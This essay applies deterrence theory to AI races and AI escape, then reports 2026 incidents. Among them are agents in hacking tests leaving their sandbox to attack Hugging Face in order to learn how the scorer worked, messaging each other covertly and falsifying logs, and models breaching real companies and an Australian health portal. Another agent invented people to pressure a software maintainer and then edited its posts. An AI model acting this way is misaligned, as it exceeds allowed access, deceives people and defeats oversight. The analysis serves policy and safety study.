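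Rendall and colleagues treat Perimeter as a precedent for handing launch decisions to AI, and think weaker states that are losing ground might be tempted to do so. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, and noted that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to keep launch decisions in human hands. He worries more about AI agents in neighbouring systems, whose behaviour may be hard to predict. Perimeter, by contrast, followed a fixed sequence of conditions, so its designers knew what was supposed to set it off.

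### Whether an AI escape could serve as the threat

A government might try to use the risk of an AI escape as Schelling's threatener uses the risk of war. It would tell its rival, in effect, that the race will continue to endanger them both until the rival drops out. Powell thinks brinkmanship may apply wherever both sides consider some outcome worse than giving in and can raise the risk of that outcome without choosing it, and a catastrophic AI escape seems to meet these conditions.

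It may not qualify for everyone, though. Suppose the leaders of the first invented state above came to believe that a rival with superintelligence would subjugate them, and considered that as bad as the disaster itself. Their loss from giving in, s, would rise from 10 to 190, and their resolve from 10 percent to 100 percent. No risk of escape, however high, would then make them yield. Leaders who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage may well think this way.

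Schelling's examples suggest that even when leaders fear an AI's escape more than defeat, the threat works only if the rival can see the risk and reduce it by backing down, and the threatener can adjust the risk.

A rival can probably see that a race to superintelligence is under way, and may hear of systems that disobeyed their developers, but neither the rival nor the threatener knows how likely a catastrophic escape is. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. The threat doesn't strictly require precision, since nobody on Schelling's irregular slope knows exactly how great the danger is. But everyone on the slope knows they could fall, whereas a government that trusts its engineers, or considers escape a fantasy, will not feel threatened at all.

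In a crisis over a city, withdrawal lets both sides stand down their forces, which removes most of the added danger. If a rival withdraws from the race to superintelligence, the threatener's own system may still escape, so the danger may not fall much. To apply the earlier arithmetic of assurance, suppose the chance of an escape is 10 percent if the rival keeps racing, he would lose 100 if one happened, and he expects to gain 5 by racing. If withdrawing removed the danger completely, it would reduce his expected loss by 10, so he would stop. If the threatener carried on alone and the chance fell only to 8 percent, withdrawing would reduce his expected loss by only 2, so he would keep racing.

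The threatener could improve these odds by promising to slow down once the rival had stopped. He would then give up some of what he hoped to win, and the rival would have to trust him to keep the promise. Once a system has escaped, no concession helps, because the system will not stop when the rival gives in.

Developers can crudely adjust the risk of an escape by giving a system less computing power, restricting its access to networks or testing it for longer before release, but they don't know how much these choices change the risk. Schelling describes a driver who threatens an armed hitchhiker by speeding up, which works because the danger rises gradually with speed. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to skid at sixty, the driver could not threaten a moderate risk, and the hitchhiker would know it. An AI system's danger might rise gradually with its abilities, but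 it might also jump when the system becomes able to get around its restrictions. Shanahan expects that enforcing limits on what advanced agents do will be much harder than directing them towards particular tasks.

There is still a serious case that the risk of escape could deter. Schelling observes that a threat of this kind may exist whether or not anyone intends it. Governments that take precautions in a crisis raise the risk of accidental war as a by-product, and their opponents must allow for that. Similarly, no government would need to threaten an escape. If leaders on both sides came to fear one, each might avoid steps that would make the other race harder. If developers were cutting corners mainly because they feared losing, the danger might also fall a good deal when one side withdrew, because a developer with no close rival could spend more time on safety. In that case the drop from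 10 to 8 percent in the example is much too small.

This argument is plausible, though how much racing adds to the danger has to be worked out with the models of AI races. But it assumes that the winner would use its lead to be cautious, when the lead might instead tempt it to finish sooner. The argument also works better as a reason for both sides to slow down than as a way for one of them to win. A state that backs out of a nuclear crisis loses the dispute but regains most of its safety at once, whereas a state that quits the AI race on its own loses its place and is still exposed to whatever its rival builds.

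## Which assumptions of deterrence fail when the weapon can act for itself

Brinkmanship relies on a danger that a government only partly controls. If an AI system escapes, its owner may have no control over it at all, and some of the five assumptions behind deterrence would then hold much better than others.

### How far the nuclear comparison carries

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Iskander Rehman says he thinks Cold War ideas about mutual vulnerability and escalation remain useful for thinking about AI, partly because strategists have produced nothing as rich about AI itself. Much of his argument concerns the second strike, which a very capable AI might make impossible by finding submarines from tiny changes in water temperature or tracking missile launchers on roads and railways. But Rehman expects AI to help hide weapons too. It could insert fake images into satellite feeds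 or steer underwater drones that imitate a submarine. Any lead might be brief and hard to measure. He concludes that advanced AI is more likely to "accelerate and distort" deterrence than to end it.

He also lists ways the comparison fails. After the first Soviet nuclear test, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, but some officials in Washington still did not believe the result. Rehman doubts that anything similar will reveal the first superintelligence. Private companies build the leading AI systems, and in a crisis a company might act on its own. An advanced AI could also have a will of its own, which a bomb never could.

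Rehman's conclusion is plausible for AI that obeys its owner, but it rests mostly on the contest between hiding and finding missiles, which has little bearing on AI that does not obey. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and wants a ban on superintelligence, argues in the online magazine Persuasion that all international security arrangements assume human control of the most dangerous weapons, and he thinks superintelligence would overturn those arrangements. They disagree less than they seem to, because Rehman is mostly describing a better tool, while Miotti is describing an agent with its own goals.

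### A weapon that acts without an order

The victim of a missile strike can usually infer that somebody decided to launch it, but the victim of an attack by an escaped AI can't infer that anybody decided to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies to AI an old worry about nuclear weapons, that there is always someone who fails to receive the orders. An escaped AI poses a different problem, because it may have received its orders and acted against them.

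Automation alone does not break the assumption. Rehman quotes a 2022 North Korean statement that a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered the country's command system. That is an order given in advance, and a rival can avoid triggering it.

Even after an AI escapes, the builder still controls its other weapons and the victim still controls its own. The victim can therefore keep deterring attacks that the builder might order. A defender of deterrence could also argue for holding each government responsible for whatever its AI does, ordered or not, so that the threat of retaliation would deter carelessness.

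International law partly supports holding a state responsible for what its AI does. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) points out that a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs. If a military cyber command fields an autonomous system, the state is responsible whether a person or the system carried out the action. The International Court of Justice set a much harder test for private groups, under which even financing, equipping and planning an operation did not make a state responsible for it. Companies build the leading AI systems, so a government could often truthfully say that an escaped AI was not its own. A rival might retaliate anyway, but it would have a weaker case to present to its allies.

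### Harm that falls on the builder, or on everyone

Deterrence by punishment assumes that the target can avoid harm by changing its behavior. The harm from an escaped AI would not depend on what the victim did, so it is useless as a punishment. An escape would begin on the builder's own computers, so the builder may well be the first victim, and copies could spread from there to anyone. On a smaller scale, NotPetya, a destructive program that American prosecutors attribute to Russian military intelligence, was aimed at Ukraine in 2017 but spread by itself to other countries. Malik and colleagues cite an estimate of $10 billion in damage across 65 countries. Most of the victims could not have avoided it by treating Russia differently.

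A builder that expects to be hurt first by an escape has some reason to be careful even without a threat from abroad, but it may still take too little care. Suppose precautions cost 8 and reduce the chance of an escape from 10 percent to 4 percent. An escape would do 100 in damage to the builder and 1,000 to the rest of the world. The precautions would save the builder an expected 6, which is less than they cost, so it doesn't take them, although they would save everyone together an expected 66. If a rival credibly threatens to inflict a further 100 in damage on the builder after any escape, the builder's expected saving rises to 12 and it takes the precautions. Deterrence can therefore still do some good, provided the weapon behind the threat remains under the rival's control.

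### Assurance from an owner who cannot deliver it

The promise to hold back can be hard to believe even when the owner controls the weapon, because the steps that make a threat more frightening also make the promise less convincing. Pauly (2024) calls this the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*.

In the cases Pauly studies, the coercer could hold back, but the target doubts that he will. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) deals with a similar fear, that a state with a decisive lead in AI would use it to destroy another country's ability to survive, which the paper calls "trampling". A government might calm that fear by changing how it behaves. But if an AI has escaped its control, the government may sincerely want to hold back and be unable to.

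How much this weakens a threat depends on what stands behind it. In the earlier arithmetic, the threat worked if (p − q) × C exceeded the rival's gain G, where p was the chance of harm if he acted and q the chance if he behaved. Now let t be the chance that the builder orders the harm if the rival acts, u the chance that it does so if he behaves, and e the chance of an escape, which is the same either way. If an escape happens, the rival suffers whatever he chose, so his choice matters only in the remaining cases:

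p − q = (1 − e) × (t − u).

Suppose t is one half, u is zero, C is 100 and G is 30. With no risk of escape, the left side of the condition is 50. A 10 percent risk lowers it to 45, and the threat still works. The threat fails only when the risk reaches 40 percent. This supports the defender of deterrence, since a modest risk of escape only slightly weakens a threat made with obedient weapons.

The answer does not cover a threat that depends on the AI itself. Once that system has escaped, t and u are equal, so the rival gains nothing by complying. The answer also fails if the builder wants to deter an attack on its AI project. A rival might think that wrecking the project would cut the risk of escape from 20 percent to 5 percent. If he expects to lose 1,000 from an escape, the attack is worth 150 to him, and a threat worth at most 50 will not stop him.

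### Punishing a fellow victim

Punishing the government that owned an escaped AI will not stop the AI, even if the victim knows whose it was. That government may itself be struggling to restore its hospitals. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) summarises the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that autonomous weapons leave a responsibility gap, because nobody can justly be held accountable for killings that no human chose and the machine is not a moral agent. Retaliation after an escape would also kill people who had no part in the attack.

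The owner also cannot bargain on the system's behalf. In March 2025 a RAND researcher told American lawmakers that an AI might be autonomous enough to count as "an independent actor on the global stage" (The Washington Times, 2025). Whether anyone could deter such an actor is a separate question.

There is still a case for punishment, because if victims excused every escape, governments would describe deliberate attacks as escapes. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers and sees only an unreliable signal of which one struck. The defender wants to retaliate only against the guilty party. In the model, if one attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them do, because the defender's suspicion shifts towards that attacker and the others run less risk of retaliation. An escaped AI could likewise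 give cover to every state that wanted to attack.

Slides on the same research from NSI (2019), a research company, advise retaliating against the most deterrable adversaries rather than the most aggressive ones. By that reasoning, a victim should pressure AI owners, who can respond to it. But harsh punishment would lose the victim the help of the people who know the escaped system best. Penalising an owner who hides an escape or refuses to help contain it seems more sensible than penalising the escape itself. This would give owners a reason to report escapes quickly, though less reason to prevent them.

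### Leaders who want to survive but misjudge the risk

Leaders would care no less about survival if an AI escaped, but they may not see the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. They also worry that early success in aligning AI could make people complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have done.

In the example about precautions, the threat of punishment raised the builder's expected saving to 12, but only because the builder knew that the risk of escape was 10 percent. A builder who wrongly believed the risk was 1 percent would expect to save at most 2, so it would refuse to spend 8 on precautions even if it valued its survival as much as anyone.

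Other leaders may see the risk and accept it. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. Even cautious leaders face what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious of several actors decides the outcome for all. If five projects each had an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 67 percent.

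Nuclear leaders also misjudged risks. Defenders of deterrence can argue that these leaders learned, but they had Hiroshima and Nagasaki to learn from. Rehman points out that the atomic bomb's effects were immediate and visible to everyone, whereas even a powerful AI might not have much effect overnight.

### One attack on a power grid, told twice

In an invented example, two hostile countries, the builder and the victim, are in a dispute over shipping. In January, an AI system belonging to the builder shuts down most of the victim's power grid.

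In the first version, the builder's government ordered the attack. It tells the victim that the power will return when the victim's navy withdraws. The victim knows whom to blame, since the builder has to identify itself to get the concession. The victim can threaten to black out the builder's cities in return. Either side can call off its attack or threat if the other agrees to terms, so both can gain from a deal.

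In the second version, the builder's cyber command is testing the system on a simulation of the victim's power grid when the system escapes the test network and attacks the real grid. Nobody sends a demand. The builder's government learns of the attack when the victim does, and denies ordering it. Two days later, the builder's own second-largest city loses power.

The victim now has much more difficulty working out what happened. Malik and colleagues divide attribution into finding whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. After an escape, investigators could correctly identify whose system acted and still wrongly assume that somebody ordered the attack. Identifying the system's owner may also become harder. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that attackers who use AI agents may come to share the same techniques, leaving investigators unable to tell them apart by their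 habits. According to CNAS (2026), the American government has no systematic way to tell whether a cyberattack resulted from new AI capabilities or from conventional methods. The same essay, in Lawfare, describes the crash of Australia's online census in 2016. People suspected a foreign state, and it took months to establish that a badly built system had failed under an amateur attack.

The builder's denial is of little use to the victim, because a guilty government would probably deny it too. Suppose the victim starts out 80 percent sure that the attack was deliberate, and expects a denial after 90 percent of secret deliberate attacks and after every escape. The denial then lowers its confidence only to 78 percent. The blackout in the builder's own city is much better evidence. If the victim expects such a blackout after 5 percent of deliberate attacks and half of all escapes, its confidence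 falls to about 26 percent. By then two days have passed, and the victim may already have retaliated.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four RAND exercises in which current and former American officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were happening around the world. At first nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, investigators attributed the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading through networks worldwide.

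The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks, and they saw little prospect of doing both. Isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure made sense in either case. They also asked for a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack, and for a back channel to Beijing set up in advance. Two-hour discussions of a scripted crisis cannot predict what a government would do, but the two responses would conflict whatever the script.

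In the second version of the grid attack, the victim can still threaten the builder, but only to get things the builder can provide, such as the system's technical records, access to the engineers and permission to disconnect data centres. Retaliating against the builder's grid would not restore the victim's power and might cut power to the people trying to contain the AI.

Both versions may overstate what a cyberattack can do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, although Sulmeyer thinks AI may change some of the reasons.

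### When a system oversteps, and when it escapes

Whether deterrence holds depends largely on whether the owner can still stop the system. Suppose the builder had ordered its AI only to map the victim's grid, and the AI switched off one substation before its operators shut it down an hour later. The builder could apologise, pay for the damage and show that the system was off. Deterrence between the two states would probably survive, because the builder could still offer assurance and the victim would still have someone to bargain with. It survived in much the same way after India's stray missile landed in Pakistan in 2022. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* mentions AI agents that hacked into third parties during security tests in the summer of 2026, and some of those may also have been systems their owners could still stop.

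An AI that oversteps during a crisis could still be dangerous, even if its owner switches it off within an hour. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI activity below the level of open war could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual stages of escalation.

If an AI of modest ability escapes and keeps running, states can still deter one another's deliberate attacks while they try to contain it. But attributing attacks would become harder, because any later attack might come from the AI or from someone imitating it.

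Scholars of international relations call the world of states anarchic because no authority stands above them. Rendall and colleagues warn that an escaped superintelligence could become such an authority, a "hierarch", and they doubt that people could simply switch it off. It could spread copies of itself or persuade people to leave it running. They also cite a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that it might send its code to foreign governments that had little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. States might keep their missiles and go on threatening one another under such a ruler, but the threats would no longer determine who was in charge.

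Rendall and colleagues do not treat this outcome as certain. They quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The political scientist James Fearon is more sceptical, and asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. That is true, but it does not show that this threat is likely.

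## What AI systems did outside their owners' orders in 2026

Both versions of the power-grid attack are invented, but in 2026 AI systems did break into computers belonging to other companies and to a foreign government without being ordered to. The systems were agents, AI models set up to carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, and their operators were testing them at the time. Companies routinely test how well a new model can hack. For these tests, they switch off the filters that would restrain the model in public use and normally keep it in an isolated environment called a sandbox.

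Such an incident can happen when people set up the test wrongly and give the agent access they didn't intend, or when the agent overreaches, doing things nobody asked for in order to finish its task. It counts as an escape here only if the owner also cannot readily recall the system, so it matters how soon the owner noticed and whether the owner could then stop the agent.

### The attack on Hugging Face

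In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI's technical report, published that August, describes how agents got from their sandbox to the internet on 8 July and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of this. A commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did some of it while running with reduced safeguards.

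The fullest outside account comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others.

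The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that a mistake had made impossible. They had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but believed that the automated scorer would check how they had got them. So they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. The scorer did not check how the agents had got their answers, so the attack did not help them.

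Some agents recognised that they were going too far. OpenAI quotes one that paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, which makes it harder to use such records to prove that an attack was an accident.

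OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to an ExploitGym test, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They repaired it and testing resumed on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

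Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, after a new alert, OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents. In the hypothetical grid attack, the builder learns of the damage at the same time as the victim, but OpenAI found this evidence several days after Hugging Face knew of the attack.

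Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it was able to stop the agents. It halted the tests and by 23 July had shut down work involving that family of models, except for one version that it found and shut down on 29 July. Removing what the agents had left behind was harder. On 19 July, agents running a different model came across material left by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access inside OpenAI.

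This was overreach on a large scale, and OpenAI's weak containment made it possible. For more than a week it also looked much like an escape, because the agents were acting beyond their orders and OpenAI could not recall them without knowing they had got out. It fell short of an escape because the models ran on OpenAI's own computers and OpenAI was able to shut them down when it tried.

The account of how OpenAI responded comes from OpenAI itself, and METR did not examine the response. METR spent six days on the premises and looked mostly at one week in July. It also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable".

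### Breaches that Anthropic found afterwards

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, a competitor, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports on a review of 141,006 test runs. In six runs, a Claude model broke into an organisation's real systems, and three organisations were affected. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the first day of the search, found all three incidents on 23 and 24 July, and began telling the victims on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

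These incidents began with misconfiguration. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the tests, they were online. The models differed in what they did when the evidence suggested that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and carried on.
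- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Its reasoning noted early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

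Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and METR had not yet done a planned outside review. The judgment seems fair for the third model but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after its mistaken belief had been corrected. None of the three incidents was an escape, since the models did not copy themselves out or deliberately try to leave the test. Still, Anthropic could hardly be said to have had control in April, when it did not know that anything had happened.

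### The British government's own test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests developers' models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in late July. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. According to Scientific American, AISI considered this its clearest example yet of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions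 to do so.

AISI says that nothing escaped from a sandbox. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and they did not try to break into its own systems. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within the rules, but the agent also overstepped in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. The incident is therefore better described as overreach, made worse by misconfiguration. The first of these actions took place on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

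The AISI and Anthropic figures are not directly comparable. About 8 percent of AISI's runs went out of bounds, but that count includes failed attempts, and AISI had itself given the agents internet access. Anthropic counted successful break-ins and found them in one in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed. AISI's runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, much as OpenAI's agents did. The one-in-a-million figure for nuclear weapons assumed independent failures, which nobody can assume of agents that leave each other instructions.

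### A foreign government's health portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, after the site denied it some information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The agent read aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or kept access afterwards.

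The agent overreached, since its task was to look things up and it was not taking part in a hacking exercise. This was not an escape, because the agent apparently did nothing more once it had what it was looking for, and for almost two months nobody was trying to recall it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinators did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

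ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". That may be true, but an hour's delay can matter a great deal in a crisis between hostile states.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

Another incident in 2026 came closer to a clash between nuclear powers, but no AI system escaped. In the Intercept article *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, Biddle (2026) writes that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report that spring. The report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle takes these details from a CNN report of 18 September, so his article does not independently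 confirm them.

If the account is right, people relied on a faulty tool, the kind of failure that official testing rules aim to catch. It resembles NORAD's false alarm of 1979. It differs from the break-ins in a way that matters for deterrence, because if American forces had boarded the ship, China would have been right to think that the American government had ordered it, however bad the reason. Biddle's headline overstates the facts he gives, since seizing a ship might not have led to war.

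### How much the incidents establish

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Capable agents do things that nobody ordered, and their owners may be slow to notice. But none of the four cases above shows a system that kept running for long despite its owner's efforts to stop it.

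The evidence of hostile aims is weaker still. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' written reasoning is mostly about the tests they were trying to pass. Such reasoning is imperfect evidence, especially from agents that were trying to falsify records, but it is the best available, and all of it suggests that the agents did not have hostile aims.

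People who accept these facts disagree about what they mean for the future. Biddle compares the agents to a guided missile that veers off course, and objects to reading bad intentions into them. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Biddle is right that none of the incidents required malice, but his comparison is poor. Unlike a stray missile, an agent can recruit others and cover its tracks, even if it wishes no one harm.

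### What the victims' governments did about the owners

The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), an opinion piece by Cory Alpert, argues that the Medicare breach first raised the prospect of hostile actions caused by AI systems "without a political decision behind them". Australia had to decide how to respond to an owner that had not ordered the intrusion.

The Australian government treated the breach as a matter for the company and perhaps the police. Albanese expressed his "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime, and began a forensic investigation with help from its signals intelligence agency. It also asked why its own systems had missed the intrusion. The deputy prime minister,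 Richard Marles, called the breach unacceptable but its impact "relatively minor". By December the breach had strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

A calm response was easy because the damage was small and the owner was a company from an allied country. OpenAI had also come forward by itself, and its admission was much easier to believe than the builder's denial in the grid example. If Australian investigators had found the intruder in July, without that explanation, they could reasonably have suspected a foreign state.

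Much of Albanese's anger was about the delay and the misdirected email. That fits the idea that victims should punish concealment more than the accident itself. But the possibility of criminal charges for the break-in might lead the next company that finds such a case in its records to keep quiet.

Biddle recounts that in the United States the disclosures led to proposed legislation for an emergency "kill switch" and to a call from Senator Bernie Sanders to halt AI development. Although an American company had built Mythos 5, Britain would have been responsible for what the model did in AISI's tests, because AISI is part of the British state and states are responsible for the acts of their own organs. AISI reported the activity to GitHub, where most of it took place, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had approached.

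## Defence documents that treat loss of control as a reliability problem

Most defence documents on AI, in the United States and among its allies, treat loss of control as a reliability problem, meaning a malfunction whose rate engineers can measure and reduce through testing and redesign. The Pentagon takes this approach to the weapons covered by Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons. The directive excludes autonomous "cyberspace capabilities" and anything that is not a weapon, so it would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face even if the American military had been running them.

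### What counts as a failure

The latest public version of the directive is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons that attack only targets an operator has chosen. Its stated aim is to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to attacks on the wrong people or things. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes the same words from the original 2012 version.

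The Pentagon defines failure to include any inability of a system to perform "as intended or designed", which is broad enough to cover an AI escaping its owner's control. The causes it lists are human error, malfunctions, coding mistakes, lost communications, jamming, enemy cyberattacks and surprises on the battlefield. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include a working system that pursues goals other than those it was given.

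The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The Pentagon adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Officials who regulated nuclear weapons faced the same always/never problem and eventually specified a number for acceptable risk. The directive gives no number and has a senior official oversee how minimum thresholds are set.

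People are responsible for preventing failures. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association pointed out that the Pentagon left this phrase undefined in 2023. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service reads it as requiring a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three senior officials before the military puts them into use. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when the military need is urgent.

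The directive's technical requirements are sensible. The weapon must break off an attack, or ask its operator for instructions, if it cannot finish within set limits of time and place. Operators need clear procedures for switching it off. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and try it against "adaptive adversaries". But these adversaries are enemies who jam or deceive the weapon, and the directive does not require testing whether the weapon would deceive its testers.

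The directive also has gaps in coverage. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters in 2023 that it bans no particular weapon and does not apply to the science and technology phase, which Breaking Defense describes as laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. OpenAI was at a comparable stage, testing an unreleased model, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because of doctrine and policy alone. Only the crew's obedience to a rule keeps these weapons from choosing their own targets. Outsiders have difficulty judging how well the reviews work because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through them, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker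 questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

### From careful testing to faster adoption

In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created by Congress and chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wanted the government to have "justified confidence" in its AI systems, mainly through better testing and evaluation. The commissioners thought militaries could lawfully use properly designed and tested autonomous weapons if a human authorised their use. They made an exception for nuclear weapons and asked the United States to affirm that only people may order a nuclear launch.

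President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, known as NSM-25, came closer to addressing the problem of escape. It directed the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to test at least two leading models for dangerous abilities before release, with the companies' consent. These abilities included carrying out malicious behaviour autonomously. A framework issued with the memorandum barred agencies from removing humans from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

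President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance" on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons or the separate understanding between the American and Chinese presidents on human control of launch decisions. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritising governance to prioritising speed.

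Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, argued in the AI strategy he issued on 9 January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). "Alignment" here could refer to an AI system's goals or to agreement between departments. Either way, Hegseth was asking his staff to accept more risk to avoid delay.

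The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that vendors were ordered to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took what the association calls unprecedented coercive measures against the company.

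NSPM-11 requires all AI used for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It calls this requirement "assurance", a use of the word unrelated to the assurance that accompanies a deterrent threat. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions, and robustness means maintaining performance when conditions change. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. It is close to what researchers call alignment, and agencies must prioritise research on it.

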